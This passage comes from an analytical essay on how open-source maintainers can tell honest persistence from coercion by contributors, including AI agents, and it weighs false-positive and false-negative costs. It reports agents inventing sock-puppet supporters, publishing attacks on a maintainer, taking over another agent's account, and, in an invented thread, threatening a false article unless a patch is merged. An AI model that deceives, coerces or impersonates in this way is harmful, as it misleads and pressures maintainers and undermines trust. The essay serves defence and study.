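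None of this shows how often agents invent supporters for ordinary patches. Every run in both studies involved a hacking challenge, and AISI's runs had the cyber filters off. MJ Rathbun, which had combative instructions and no supervision, published its attack on Shambaugh under its usual name.

### Real users who support a patch

Genuine support tends to be uneven. Suppose three people comment on the Portuguese fix. An accountant in Lisbon posts a date from an invoice that the library misread. A developer in Brazil has tried the patch and says it works except for dates in March. The maintainer of another package links to a test that has been failing since spring. Each of them adds something the others didn't know, and one has found a fault in the patch. All three findings would still be useful to the library's maintainer even if one person had written all the comments.

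Other genuine support looks suspicious. People create a GitHub account just to report one bug, write "same here" and never return, so the account is new and empty. Five colleagues may comment within an hour because one of them mentioned the issue at lunch. A contributor may also have asked them to comment, which is fine if the issue affects them and they say how they heard about it. The maintainer should still count them as closer to one voice than five.

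AI has also made wording a poor guide to whether complaints come from different people. Twenty real users may submit similar paragraphs because they asked the same chatbot to polish their complaints, and one operator can have a model write twenty complaints in different styles, with different mistakes.

Mythos 5 itself relied on very weak evidence when judging whether people were fake. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often said that exercise designers had invented this person. Its evidence was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, and that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools and invited contributions. All of this is common among real developers. A maintainer reasons in much the same way if they decide that a user is a sock puppet because the account is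 new, the replies are quick and the prose sounds like a chatbot's.

A second identity is not always a sock puppet. Someone who contributes under a pseudonym is still one voice. A developer may have separate accounts for work and private projects, which misleads nobody as long as the two don't support each other. An operator may also have one agent write a patch and another review it. If the patch description discloses this, the maintainer can give the review the modest weight it deserves. But if the reviewing account poses as an unrelated contributor, the review is deceptive even if every technical remark in it is correct.

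### Why one false supporter is enough

To judge repeated messages, a maintainer has to consider how many came before and what answer the contributor has already had. A sock puppet's first message, however, is already wrongful. It can be courteous, arrive three weeks after the patch and never mention the maintainer, so someone looking for escalation would miss it.

A legitimate follow-up, such as "I wrote this patch, and I'd like a review," still works if the maintainer knows everything about who sent it. But if a patch's author writes "I have no connection with the author, and I think this patch is safe," the message works only while the maintainer doesn't know who sent it, which they would certainly want to know.

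A good patch doesn't excuse invented supporters. A contributor might have fixed a serious bug, waited six months and then invented two users to get attention. Many people would sympathise, and the library might well be better with the patch merged. But the contributor could have posted the failing dates under their own name, and now somebody else's patch with one honest supporter has moved down the queue. The maintainer also has less reason to believe the next users who complain.

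Someone who expects prejudice may have a better excuse for submitting work under a false identity, since they want reviewers to judge only the code. This hides who the contributor is but doesn't invent agreement. It becomes sock puppetry only if the contributor uses their old identity to praise the new one.

AISI never told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but that does not make the false review any less misleading to the maintainer.

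A volunteer maintainer usually can't prove that two accounts belong to one party, because they can't see login records or compare internet addresses. The platform can, so a maintainer with good grounds for suspicion can report the accounts to it without naming anyone in the thread. In the meantime, the maintainer can ask each supporter for a date that fails, or for what they checked in their review, and base the decision on the answers that hold up when checked. This keeps invented supporters from gaining influence through numbers without disadvantaging real users.

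## Judging a series of messages instead of a single one

Most of the emails that pushed Lasse Collin to hand over xz could have passed for ordinary complaints if each had arrived alone. A maintainer has to compare each message with earlier ones to notice such a campaign. English courts do this when they look for a course of conduct, and it seems to help software too. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) cites earlier work in which considering the preceding conversation reduced both false alarms and missed cases in predicting toxic (rude or disrespectful) comments.

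### What to record about each message

Seven facts about each of the contributor's messages are worth noting:

- the time since the contributor's last message
- any new technical content, such as a test, a measurement or a changed patch
- who or what the message is about
- where the contributor posted it
- whom it addresses, including anyone copied in
- any consequence it mentions, and whether a merge would prevent it
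- the answer it follows, which may be silence, a request for changes, a refusal or a final refusal.

The last of these affects how to read the others, since a bare ping is normal after silence but not after a final refusal.

The list omits tone because honest people sometimes lose their temper, and anyone can have a language model make a threat sound friendly. It also omits motive because a maintainer can only guess at it.

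Few threads need such a record. GitHub already stores the times, places and names, so a maintainer can wait until someone carries on after a refusal and then reconstruct the rest in a few minutes. The outcome of a pull request is a poor substitute for the record. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests. Among the merged ones, 15.4% had needed explicit help from a reviewer, which the label "merged" doesn't show.

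### One thread with two endings

Suppose an agent submits the Portuguese fix to the date library and pings the maintainer after two weeks without a reply. The maintainer says the fix is too slow, and the agent posts a faster version. The maintainer then closes the pull request because another package will soon handle all non-English dates. The agent appeals angrily: "This is ridiculous. I did everything you asked, and that package doesn't even have a release date." The maintainer thinks it over and replies that they will still wait for the package and that the decision is final.

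The agent's fifth message is worded the same in both versions of the story: "Thank you for looking at this again. I still think users need the fix." The table lists all eight of the agent's messages in each version.

| Message | Days since last | New technical content | About | Where | Addressed to | Stated consequence | Answer it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | The fix, with tests | Code | Pull request | Maintainer | None | None yet |
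| 2 | 16 | None | Code | Pull request | Maintainer | None | Silence |
| 3 | 2 | Faster version, with timings | Code | Pull request | Maintainer | None | Request for changes |
| 4 | 1 | The other package has no release date | Code and the decision | Pull request | Maintainer | None | Refusal |
| 5, honest | 1 | None | Code | Pull request | Maintainer | None | Final refusal |
| 6, honest | 20 | Draft note on unsupported dates | Manual | New pull request | Maintainer | None | Final refusal of the fix |
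| 7, honest | 2 | Shorter note | Manual | New pull request | Maintainer | None | Request for changes |
| 8, honest | 130 | Dates that the other package, now released, misreads | Code | Original pull request | Maintainer | None | Final refusal, five months old |
| 5, coercive | 1 | None | Code | Pull request | Maintainer and their employer | None | Final refusal |
| 6, coercive | 2 | None | Maintainer | Pull request | Maintainer and their employer | An article about the refusal, unless the patch goes in | Silence |
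| 7, coercive | 1 | None | Maintainer | Private email | Maintainer | The article will falsely say that the maintainer turns away Portuguese speakers, unless the patch goes in | Request to stop |
| 8, coercive | 3 | None | Code | Pull request | Maintainer | None | Silence |

The record first differs at message 5, and only in who receives it. That isn't enough to show that the agent is applying pressure, because it may have misread the maintainer's profile and taken the employer for the library's owner. The maintainer can ask why the agent copied in the employer, and watch what it does next.

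Message 6 is pressure because it adds nothing about the code, it is about the maintainer, and a merge would make the article go away. Message 7 is coercion because the maintainer has a right not to be lied about.

Message 8 reads, "Just checking whether you've had time to think about the patch. No rush at all!" It is the friendliest message in the thread, but the agent is asking for an answer to the threat in message 7, which still stands. A second maintainer who started reading at message 8 would see nothing wrong.

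The rudest message is the fourth, which appears in both versions. A maintainer who watched only the tone would have worried about the honest agent at that point and relaxed a day later, just as the other agent was copying in the maintainer's employer. The shrinking gaps between messages are no better as a sign, because they fall from 16 days to one in the shared half only because the maintainer has started to reply.

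### Forecasting hostile turns

Real threads are messier, and a busy maintainer might want software to read them. Researchers have worked for years on programs that predict whether a conversation will turn hostile. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) used 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors, paired by discussion page. Both discussions in a pair began civilly, but one ended in a personal attack. The program had to identify which one, given only the first comment and the first reply.

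Opening comments that asked direct questions or began a sentence with "you" more often led to attacks. Thanks, greetings and cautious phrases such as "it seems" were more common in discussions that stayed calm. Given pairs of discussions, a statistical model that used these cues correctly picked the one that led to an attack 61.6% of the time, or 64.9% with the help of an existing toxicity score, compared with 50% for guessing. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs, so the first exchange helps to predict an attack, but not reliably.

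Later programs, such as the model in *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), update their forecast after every comment. This is closer to the position of a maintainer, who has to judge messages as they arrive without knowing whether an attack will ever come. Forecasting this way is hard. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The best model was right about 71% of the time, but it gave a false alarm in 34% of the conversations that stayed civil. None of the 13 had a false alarm rate below 33%.

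Tran and colleagues also tested whether models withdraw a warning when a conversation calms down. The most accurate model withdrew one correctly in 8.4% of all conversations and wrongly in 6.6%, so its withdrawals were right only slightly more often than wrong. Such a system would not reliably withdraw its warning about a contributor who apologises and returns to the code.

People are better than models at waiting when a tense conversation might recover. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers reveal conversations from the same forum one comment at a time and raise an alarm if they expected an attack. In their second round, the volunteers gave false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for a leading model on the same sample, though they also missed more of the attacks. On average, they raised the alarm at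 a lower level of tension than the model did, by the model's own measure, but they held back when they expected the mood to improve.

The researchers then had the model do something similar. When it was about to raise an alarm, it generated ten possible next replies and waited if at least eight of them would ease the tension. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the model caught only 68.4% of the attacks, down from 76.1%. Nine volunteers is a small group, but their approach suits message 5 in the invented thread. The maintainer loses little by waiting for message 6, which makes the agent's goal clear.

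*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) draws on 159 GitHub threads that became toxic and 207 ordinary ones from the same projects. A median of three comments separated the first sign of trouble from the first toxic comment. The gap was less than a day in 64% of the toxic threads but more than a week in a quarter of them, so a few quiet days don't mean that a dispute is over.

The early signs were mostly bitter frustration, in 43% of the comments the researchers had labelled for tone, and impatience, in 23%. Only 6% were insulting. This makes persistence harder to judge, because impatience here means dissatisfaction with a delay, and an honest contributor who has waited six weeks for a review has good reason to express it.

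Imran and colleagues had a language model summarise how the participants in a thread were treating each other, and then estimate from the summary alone how likely the thread was to turn toxic. With the best settings, 94.5% of the model's warnings were correct and it caught 86.2% of the toxic threads. On 308 older GitHub threads that other researchers had labelled, it caught about the same share of toxic threads, but a quarter of its warnings were false.

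These figures come from an easier test than the 71% on Reddit, which is much lower. The model made a single forecast for each toxic thread, using everything before the first toxic comment. A program monitoring a live thread must forecast again after every comment, without advance notice of when the first toxic one will appear, and each forecast could be a false alarm.

### Why courteous pressure gets through

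In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Google tried to find unpleasant code reviews without reading the comments. They studied "pushback", which they defined as a perception of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. The study concerns how contributors feel when reviewers are hard on them, but the method could also be used to study contributors who press maintainers.

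They flagged a review if it took more than 48 minutes of the reviewer's active time, more than 112 minutes of the author's, or at least nine batches of comments. Each cut-off marked roughly the longest tenth of reviews at Google. They then compared the flags with survey answers from developers there, 1,317 of whom completed at least the first part. The flags caught between 87% and 100% of the reviews that had left authors with a given bad feeling, such as frustration, but only 6% to 11% of the flagged reviews had produced that feeling. Some authors described their long reviews as good lessons.

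The length of an exchange is therefore a poor reason to suspect anyone, and using it would put agents at a particular disadvantage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. A fixed limit on rounds would therefore flag agents more often than people, even if no agent pressured anyone.

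In *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review* (2022), Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues tested Google's method and a detector of toxic wording on open-source projects. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Google's method scored 0.69 inside the company but 0.45 on GitHub, where random guessing would have scored about 0.38. It did worse on GitHub partly because GitHub doesn't record how long people actively work on a review. The wording detector's score fell less, from 0.91 on issues to 0.84 on code reviews.

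One of the comments that the wording detector missed began "Please consider" and went on to demand that somebody close a pull request "ASAP". Such programs miss polite pressure partly because, in their training examples, thanks and "could you" usually appear in pleasant conversations.

The labels are a deeper problem, because most of this research counts a conversation as having gone wrong only if it contains a rude comment or a personal attack. The coercive thread contains neither after message 4, so a researcher following those rules could label messages 5 to 8 as civil. A model that learned those labels perfectly would then ignore the messages it most needs to detect, and more training data labeled the same way wouldn't help.

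The GitHub model is also instructed to leave technical claims out of its summary. That makes sense for predicting insults, but a maintainer judging persistence needs to know whether the fifth follow-up contains a new test, which the summary would omit. The scheme used for the model's tone labels also counts any warning of a negative consequence as a "threat", such as a warning that further replies will get someone blocked from the project. A maintainer who firmly tells a persistent agent to stop could therefore look like the aggressor.

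### Tests of agents that press over several turns

Research from 2026 has begun to consider more than rudeness. *TRACE* (2026) contains a scoring guide for conversations in which a user pushes an AI model towards something harmful, which includes the rule "Multi-turn pattern outweighs surface politeness." Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, studied whether agents would help a user manipulate another person. Their labels cover scheduled follow-ups, moving the conversation to another platform and misuse of remembered details, all of which can look ordinary when each step is viewed alone. The first two correspond closely to the time and place columns in the record.

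Automated detection is still weak when it relies on vocabulary. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), simple classifiers based on word frequencies recognised manipulative replies from AI assistants with about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for 15 kinds of manipulation in 1,000 conversations, but another model plays the user and an AI judge scores the conversations. Because the user is simulated, the test can't show whether a volunteer would dread opening the project's page.

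The test most like a pull request is in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where an agent submits code with a security flaw and tries to get another agent to approve it. Across this setting and two similar ones, telling the first agent to persuade raised the approval rate by about 19 percentage points, telling it to deceive raised it by 31, and telling it to coerce raised it by 6.

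Some of that increase may be due to repetition alone. The comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an agent instructed to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection. The reviewer therefore had more chances to accept, regardless of the agent's arguments. Comparison runs in which an agent politely asks again would help maintainers by separating the effect of repetition from the effect of the arguments.

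Smith and colleagues also found that the reviewing agents never cited a threat as their reason for approving. If people behave similarly, asking a maintainer why they merged a patch won't reliably uncover coercion, and a record made at the time is better evidence. None of these experiments tested an agent pressing a human maintainer, who can get tired, mute a thread or worry about their job.

### Attacks without a gradual rise

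A record of earlier messages helps little when behavior changes suddenly. The matplotlib agent published its attack within hours of the refusal, and people can turn just as quickly. In 34 of the 198 toxic GitHub threads that Imran and colleagues first examined, the toxicity came without any earlier sign, and the researchers left those threads out of their forecasting work. The model's good results therefore don't cover sudden hostility, which a maintainer has most reason to fear from an agent.

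A maintainer shouldn't wait for a trend before acting. If one message threatens to publish a lie, its place in the sequence hardly matters. A rule such as "act after three increasingly personal messages" would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, who faced a finished article before the thread contained a second personal message.

Evidence from outside the thread also helps, particularly how the account responded to earlier refusals. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) mentions repeated submissions by the matplotlib agent and argues that policies relying on reviewers' discretion failed to handle them. A maintainer in another project who looked up the account after February 2026 would have learned more from that episode than from friendly opening messages. A new account may have no history to check. The maintainer can still see whether it links to a blog where an agent could publish, though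 many harmless contributors have one.

The record should start with the refusal, even if every message so far has been pleasant, because that is when the contributor's aim and the maintainer's decision first conflict. If an attack follows, the maintainer will have the reason for the refusal and its time in one place.

### One operator behind several accounts

Suppose one account publishes an article calling the date library's maintainer a bigot. A day later, a different account writes, "I saw that awful article. I know the author a little, and I'm sure they'd take it down if the Portuguese fix went in." Separate records for each account would show only a hostile post with no demand attached and a kind offer. If one operator runs both accounts, the post and the offer together amount to message 7.

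An agent may also change accounts without its operator planning it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents reported online, describes an agent that lost access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. If messages were grouped by account, the first agent would seem to have stopped posting.

The maintainer should therefore keep one record for each dispute, grouping messages by request and listing the account that sent each one. If a new account asks for the same patch after a final refusal, the maintainer can add its message and note any evidence that it is connected to an earlier account, such as the same unpublished timings or the same misquotation of an earlier reply. Wanting the same fix is not evidence of a connection, since unrelated users with the same bug would want it too.

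Until there is such evidence, the maintainer shouldn't hold other accounts' messages against a newcomer. The newcomer hasn't had an answer yet, so the maintainer can link to the old one and see how they respond. An honest user will usually read it and perhaps add something. The maintainer can refuse the second account's demand for a merge in exchange for removing an article, whoever sent it, without having to prove a conspiracy.

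### Agents that forget the answer

Some repetition that looks stubborn happens because an agent doesn't know the work was already submitted. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists duplicates of a still-open pull request among the reasons maintainers give for marking AI contributions as worthless. A person would rarely submit the same work twice in a week by accident, but an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can easily do so. Two agents with different operators can also submit the same work without knowing of each other.

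*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 600 rejected agent pull requests and describes some agents that kept failing to follow explicit instructions after several rounds of feedback. These agents may have forgotten the instructions, or they may have read them and failed anyway. In 38% of the 600 pull requests, no human had given a meaningful reply, so the agent had no answer to forget.

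To separate these cases, a maintainer can add a column to the record for whether each message shows knowledge of the last answer. "Any news on this?" the day after a refusal shows none. "I understand that you're waiting for the other package, but your employer may see it differently" shows that the agent knows the answer and is trying to get around it. Identical messages that don't mention the refusal suggest a scheduled job with poor notes, while messages that mention it and bring in new people or consequences suggest escalation.

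Missing memory can also hide escalation from the agent. If its notes keep the complaint but not the maintainer's explanation, Tuesday's session may start from the belief that the maintainer rejected correct code and write a more forceful message than Monday's, even though no session planned a campaign. The maintainer sees the messages escalate and has to respond to them as a series.

A maintainer can test whether an agent has forgotten a refusal by putting it where the agent's next session will find it. For example, the maintainer can write "Closed: another package will handle non-English dates. This decision is final" at the top of the pull request, above the agent's own description. An agent that rereads the page before posting will then see the refusal each time. If it stops, the problem was probably memory. If it continues, the maintainer can lock the thread and contact the operator,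 who can correct the agent's notes or switch off the job.

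## What it costs to misjudge a persistent contributor

A maintainer who locks a thread may shut out an agent that was about to post a useful test. If they leave it open, they may get another month of messages, or an article about themselves. No list of markers prevents both mistakes. How sure the maintainer should be before acting depends on how harmful and how reversible each mistake would be.

### Who pays for each mistake

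A false positive occurs when a maintainer mistakes honest persistence for pressure. The contributor loses the work they put into the patch, and some reputation if the maintainer accused them in public. If the contributor is an agent, its operator loses the work. Users are left with the bug. The project may also lose somebody who would have helped run it in five years, and nobody notices because that person never comes back.

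A false negative is pressure that a maintainer mistakes for honest persistence. It harms the maintainer most, through lost hours and worry, and contributors further down the queue wait longer. If the maintainer gives in, the project's users are affected too, as users of xz were after Lasse Collin shared control with Jia Tan. Other projects may also suffer, because an operator who sees a tactic work has a reason to use it again.

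### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 persistent threads are coercive, and a test catches 90% of the coercive threads but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 of the 10 coercive threads and about 49 of the 990 honest ones, so only 9 of its roughly 58 flags, or about 15%, would be right.

Even a decent test for escalating pressure will flag mostly legitimate contributors, because they are so common that a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

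The share of coercive threads is a made-up figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* offers a loose clue from 1,779 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as worthless AI output. Although that label is fairly provoking, only 4.1% of the authors (about 73) protested, including those who merely questioned the decision or asked the maintainer to reopen the pull request. Open hostility in the thread was therefore rarer still. The study didn't look for attacks published elsewhere.

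A maintainer can make the test's flags more likely to be right by applying it only to threads where the contributor has carried on after a final refusal. Perhaps 100 in 1,000 of these threads are coercive. The test would then catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 45 others, so two thirds of its flags would be right. This assumes the test works equally well on such threads, and it may not, since honest people are also angrier after a refusal.

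Requiring a second marker helps too. If it were as accurate as the first and unrelated to it, about three quarters of the threads showing both would be coercive. But markers are seldom unrelated. For example, someone who writes awkwardly in a second language may sound both threatening and fake.

### When to act on a suspicion

Let p be the probability that a thread is coercive. F is the cost of a false positive, and M is the cost of a false negative. Acting against the contributor is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Leaving the contributor alone has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when

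pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so

p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the maintainer should block a contributor only when coercion is more likely than not. Suppose everyone involved would lose 30 hours to an unchecked campaign, and would also lose 30 if an honest contributor were wrongly blocked, mostly in fixes that contributor would have sent later. The threshold for blocking is then 30/60, or 50%, and a flag that is right 15% of the time is far below it.

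Locking the thread is milder. If the contributor is honest, they have to email the maintainer, who rereads the discussion and unlocks it, which takes perhaps two hours between them. With F = 2, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6%, so the same 15% flag is enough to justify the lock.

M should count only the harm that the response would prevent, and a milder response prevents less. If locking the thread would stop only half of the campaign, M is 15 and the threshold rises to about 12%. If it would stop only a quarter, the threshold is about 21% and the flag no longer justifies the lock. A lock won't much hinder a contributor who already has a blog and the maintainer's email address.

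The formula also assumes that maintainers count everyone's lost time, which is hard. They feel M themselves but hear little about F. A maintainer who notices only 3 of the 30 hours lost to a wrongful block would set the threshold at 3/33, or 9%, and block a contributor flagged at 15%. A conscientious volunteer may make the opposite mistake and not count their own lost evenings.

A maintainer can decide whether to merge a patch without judging the contributor. Even if they can't tell whether the contributor is honest, they can refuse a slow patch because it is slow. They need to judge whether someone is being coercive only when deciding whether to restrict that person, so that judgment is less urgent.

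### Evidence on wrongly refused contributors

Most evidence on false positives concerns a related mistake, dismissing good work as machine-made junk. The slop study searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects and found 1,786 pull requests, in 76 projects, that maintainers had marked as slop by July 2026. Maintainers and bots closed almost all of them without merging, half within about six and a half hours.

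In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason. That is about a quarter of the pull requests, not most of them as the paper says, and 339 came from two projects. In another 117, the reason maintainers gave was that the work looked like AI. Like other reasons based on identity, this leaves the contributor nothing to improve, and if they ask what was wrong, they are persisting after a refusal.

The study can't show how many of these labels were mistaken, because its researchers relied on the maintainers' judgment of what counted as slop. They warn that inexperienced people may have written some of it. The low rate of protest is only mildly reassuring, because a newcomer who reads that their first contribution is slop may just leave, and an agent may never read the comment.

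Maintainers may refuse agents faster than human contributors. Dao and colleagues mention signals consistent with such a "bot bias", but only in a single sentence without figures. Even if the difference is real, the reason might be that agents' patches are easier to refuse.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the code the same. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether a piece was attributed to a junior or a senior author and whether the author was said to have used AI. Seniority affected how competent the author seemed, but disclosing AI use made no detectable difference. Reviewers also rated the same code as less readable and less secure when it was attributed to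 a junior author.

That is good news for people who use AI at Microsoft, where nearly all the participants used it themselves. Reviewers elsewhere may judge AI users more harshly. Butler and colleagues describe research at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, an effect that came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Neither study involved an agent acting alone. The nearest comparison is an experiment from before today's language models, in which engineers more often rejected patches labeled as machine-written.

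Bias against people has been documented for longer. Butler and colleagues report that Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined more than two million code reviews at Google and found that women, non-White engineers and older engineers met more pushback than men, White engineers and younger ones, even after accounting for seniority and time at the company. Differences in the work itself could still have contributed. The Microsoft experiment rules out such differences, but only for seniority, and its researchers roughly estimate that bias could explain a third of the gap in pushback between junior and senior engineers at Google.

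Treating a long exchange as suspicious is unfair to people who meet more pushback, as well as to agents, because those people have to write more replies to get the same patch accepted.

Newcomers to open source are also having a harder time. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Worse patches could explain the whole drop, but if maintainers have also become quicker to dismiss strangers, they have rejected some good patches that they would once have merged.

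### True reports that people dismissed

Clear cases in which a maintainer dismissed a true bug report as machine-made and later confirmed it are hard to find, partly because dismissed reports that go unchecked are never confirmed. In July 2026 a sender posted four vulnerability reports to a security mailing list that Openwall (2026) hosts. Someone on the list conceded that there might be "some substance" to them, but doubted that anyone would want to spend time on them, given the inconsistencies in the messages. The sender's mail tool was named "OpenClaw disclosure sender". The sender answered that this didn't mean the reports had bypassed human review, and claimed to be a real person. In September, Alexander (2026) told the list that the sender had since sent a private reply with letters missing from most of its opening words. The missing letters are suspicious, but they don't show whether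 the four flaws exist.

*My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories* (Rogers, 2025) describes the closest documented case. Joshua Rogers used an AI tool to find a serious flaw in software published by the browser company Opera. The flaw let any user access every server the software managed. Bugcrowd, a firm that screens such reports for companies, closed Rogers's report as impossible to reproduce and asked for a video. Rogers thought its reviewer hadn't tried to install the software. He contacted the developer, who fixed the flaw, and Opera's project published a security notice. The flaw was real, but according to Bugcrowd's records, the fix came a few hours before his report, so the order of events is unclear.

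Nobody at Bugcrowd called that report machine-made, so the case shows only that a screener can reject a true report, and that a maintainer could lose one by treating irritation as a warning sign. Rogers asked the reviewer, "did you even try to reproduce it?", which was rude but quite possibly the right question.

Limits that apply to everyone can also block a valid report before anyone has judged it. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple capped how many reports a researcher may submit, to hold back AI-generated junk. The Italian company Bynario then found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but couldn't report the flaw because the company had already reached the cap. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

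Reading every report takes a lot of time. The Next Web describes an account that posted 55 vulnerability reports within days. The security company JFrog found that 54 were fabricated and one contained a real bug. At half an hour per report, reading all 55 would take 27.5 hours, which is worthwhile only if missing the bug would do more harm than losing that time. That could easily be true for a widely used library, but it wouldn't be for many others, where a maintainer could sensibly stop at the tenth fabrication and still miss the real bug.

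These proportions can also change within months. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), the maintainer of curl reported that about 20% of the year's security reports were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. By October 2026, in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that slop had almost disappeared since the spring, and that hundreds of recent reports had all involved AI and were typically accurate. Signs of AI use therefore no longer distinguished good reports from bad ones, and a maintainer who had learned in 2025 to reject whatever sounded like a chatbot would now be rejecting every report.

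Stenberg argues that ignoring real flaws because AI found them leaves users vulnerable. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, thinks ignoring a valid report now does less harm than it used to. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he points out that maintainers can run the same models and find the same flaws, so an outsider's report is no longer scarce. If so, F is smaller than it was. But this holds only for maintainers who run the models and have time to check the results. A maintainer with five free hours a week may depend on outsiders to tell them which finding matters.

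### What undetected pressure costs maintainers

The evidence on false negatives is weaker, because researchers who study maintainers' stress rarely separate coercion from volume. On one slide in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg mentions "the burnout of saying 'This isn't real' many times a day." Afroz and colleagues collected similar accounts from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. One mentor wrote that several Python projects were skipping a mentoring programme that year because of burnout.

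Nobody in these accounts needed to threaten anyone. The accounts show how little slack maintainers have, and so how little pressure might change a decision. In the earlier model, an exhausted maintainer values each hour more, so the same hundred messages add more to k, the burden of refusing.

Assuming good faith takes effort too. In May 2026, Jacob (2026) told a security mailing list that they could no longer credibly assume another participant was acting in good faith, and that they now presumed a model had written that participant's replies. One reply had garbled the quoting and put Jacob's signature under someone else's words, so Jacob had to write again to correct the record.

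Concessions under pressure are easier to document than the stress behind them. Collin's concession is the clearest example. Rogers describes another, in which Bugcrowd kept asking for more proof of a flaw that could let one user take over another's session. After his blog post about it reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, Okta, the company responsible, awarded him $1,500. Rogers says the flaw was real, so the publicity may have corrected a mistake. Anyone watching would also have learned that a popular complaint gets results faster than a report, whether or not the complaint is fair.

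Maintainers who fail to recognise pressure can end up turning away legitimate contributors later. One mentor told the list that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Maintainers who have put up with too much tend to protect themselves with broad rules, which penalise honest newcomers for what someone else did. Dealing early with the few contributors who apply pressure therefore also protects the others.

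A harsh response to the right person can also do harm. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that Stenberg publicly ridiculed someone who had sent curl a bad AI-generated report, and that the person said this had "ruined" their professional life. After a long conversation with them, Stenberg said it was a useful reminder that such people are often just misled and might learn. He still defended ridicule as one of the better ways to get the message across. Ridicule may deter others, but a maintainer who ridicules the wrong person can't take it back. People who receive harsh feedback may also leave. Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues found that women were less motivated than men to keep working with a developer after destructive criticism.

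### Whether wrongly stopping an agent harms the agent

So far, F includes the lost fix, the operator's work and the effects on users. Whether it should also include harm to the agent depends on whether an agent can be harmed.

On one view, wrongly blocking an honest agent can't harm it, or at least there is no reason to think it does. A person who is wrongly blocked loses standing among people they respect and may remember it for years. An agent's session would have ended within minutes anyway, and the next one starts from whatever is in its files. A text attributed to the matplotlib agent and quoted on Hacker News includes the line "the pain of being silenced is real." But language models learn from human writing, where people often describe rejection, so a model could produce that sentence whether or not it felt any pain. On this view, stopping an honest agent matters only because of what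 people lose.

On the other view, the same sentence leaves the question open. No accepted test shows whether a system has experiences or interests of its own. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps and looks for ways around obstacles behaves as if it had a stake in the outcome. If it might have one, a careful person would give that possibility some weight, as many people now do for animals whose inner lives they can't observe.

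It is unclear how closing an agent's pull request would harm the agent. Closing it may frustrate a goal, but so does refusing a bad patch, and nobody thinks a maintainer must merge a bad patch out of kindness. It is also hard to say who would be harmed by a block, since the same model may be running in thousands of other sessions and the agent's notes survive. An operator can also start a thousand agents in an afternoon, and if each were owed a full hearing, whoever started the most agents would control the maintainer's time.

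A small allowance for harm to the agent seems reasonable. Suppose wrongly stopping an agent has a 1% chance of doing it harm equivalent to two hours of a person's time. That adds 0.02 hours, or about a minute, to F. The extra minute wouldn't change a decision to lock a thread, but it is enough time to write a sentence explaining the decision. The maintainer should probably explain it anyway, because the apparent agent may be a person.

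For most projects, wrongly blocking a person does more harm than wrongly blocking an agent, mainly because the person might have learned the project and stayed. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to enjoy reviewing flawed first attempts, because they could see what a newcomer had misunderstood and help. An agent may send more good patches, but reviewing its mistakes teaches nobody unless its operator is paying attention. Since maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor is a person or an agent, they should usually judge the harm of a wrongful block as if the contributor were a person.

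### Responses that can be undone

A maintainer who isn't sure about a contributor can choose a response that is easy to reverse, preferably one that also helps them learn more.

| Response | How well it can be undone | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for new evidence | There is nothing to undo | Whether the contributor has anything to add, or repeats the last message |
| Name a final answer and an appeal route | The maintainer can change the answer | Whether the contributor appeals, stops, or looks for a way round |
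| Slow the account | Fully, though an urgent report may arrive late | Whether the contributor saves the limited messages for things that matter |
| Lock the thread | Fully, and everyone can still read it | Only what the contributor does elsewhere |
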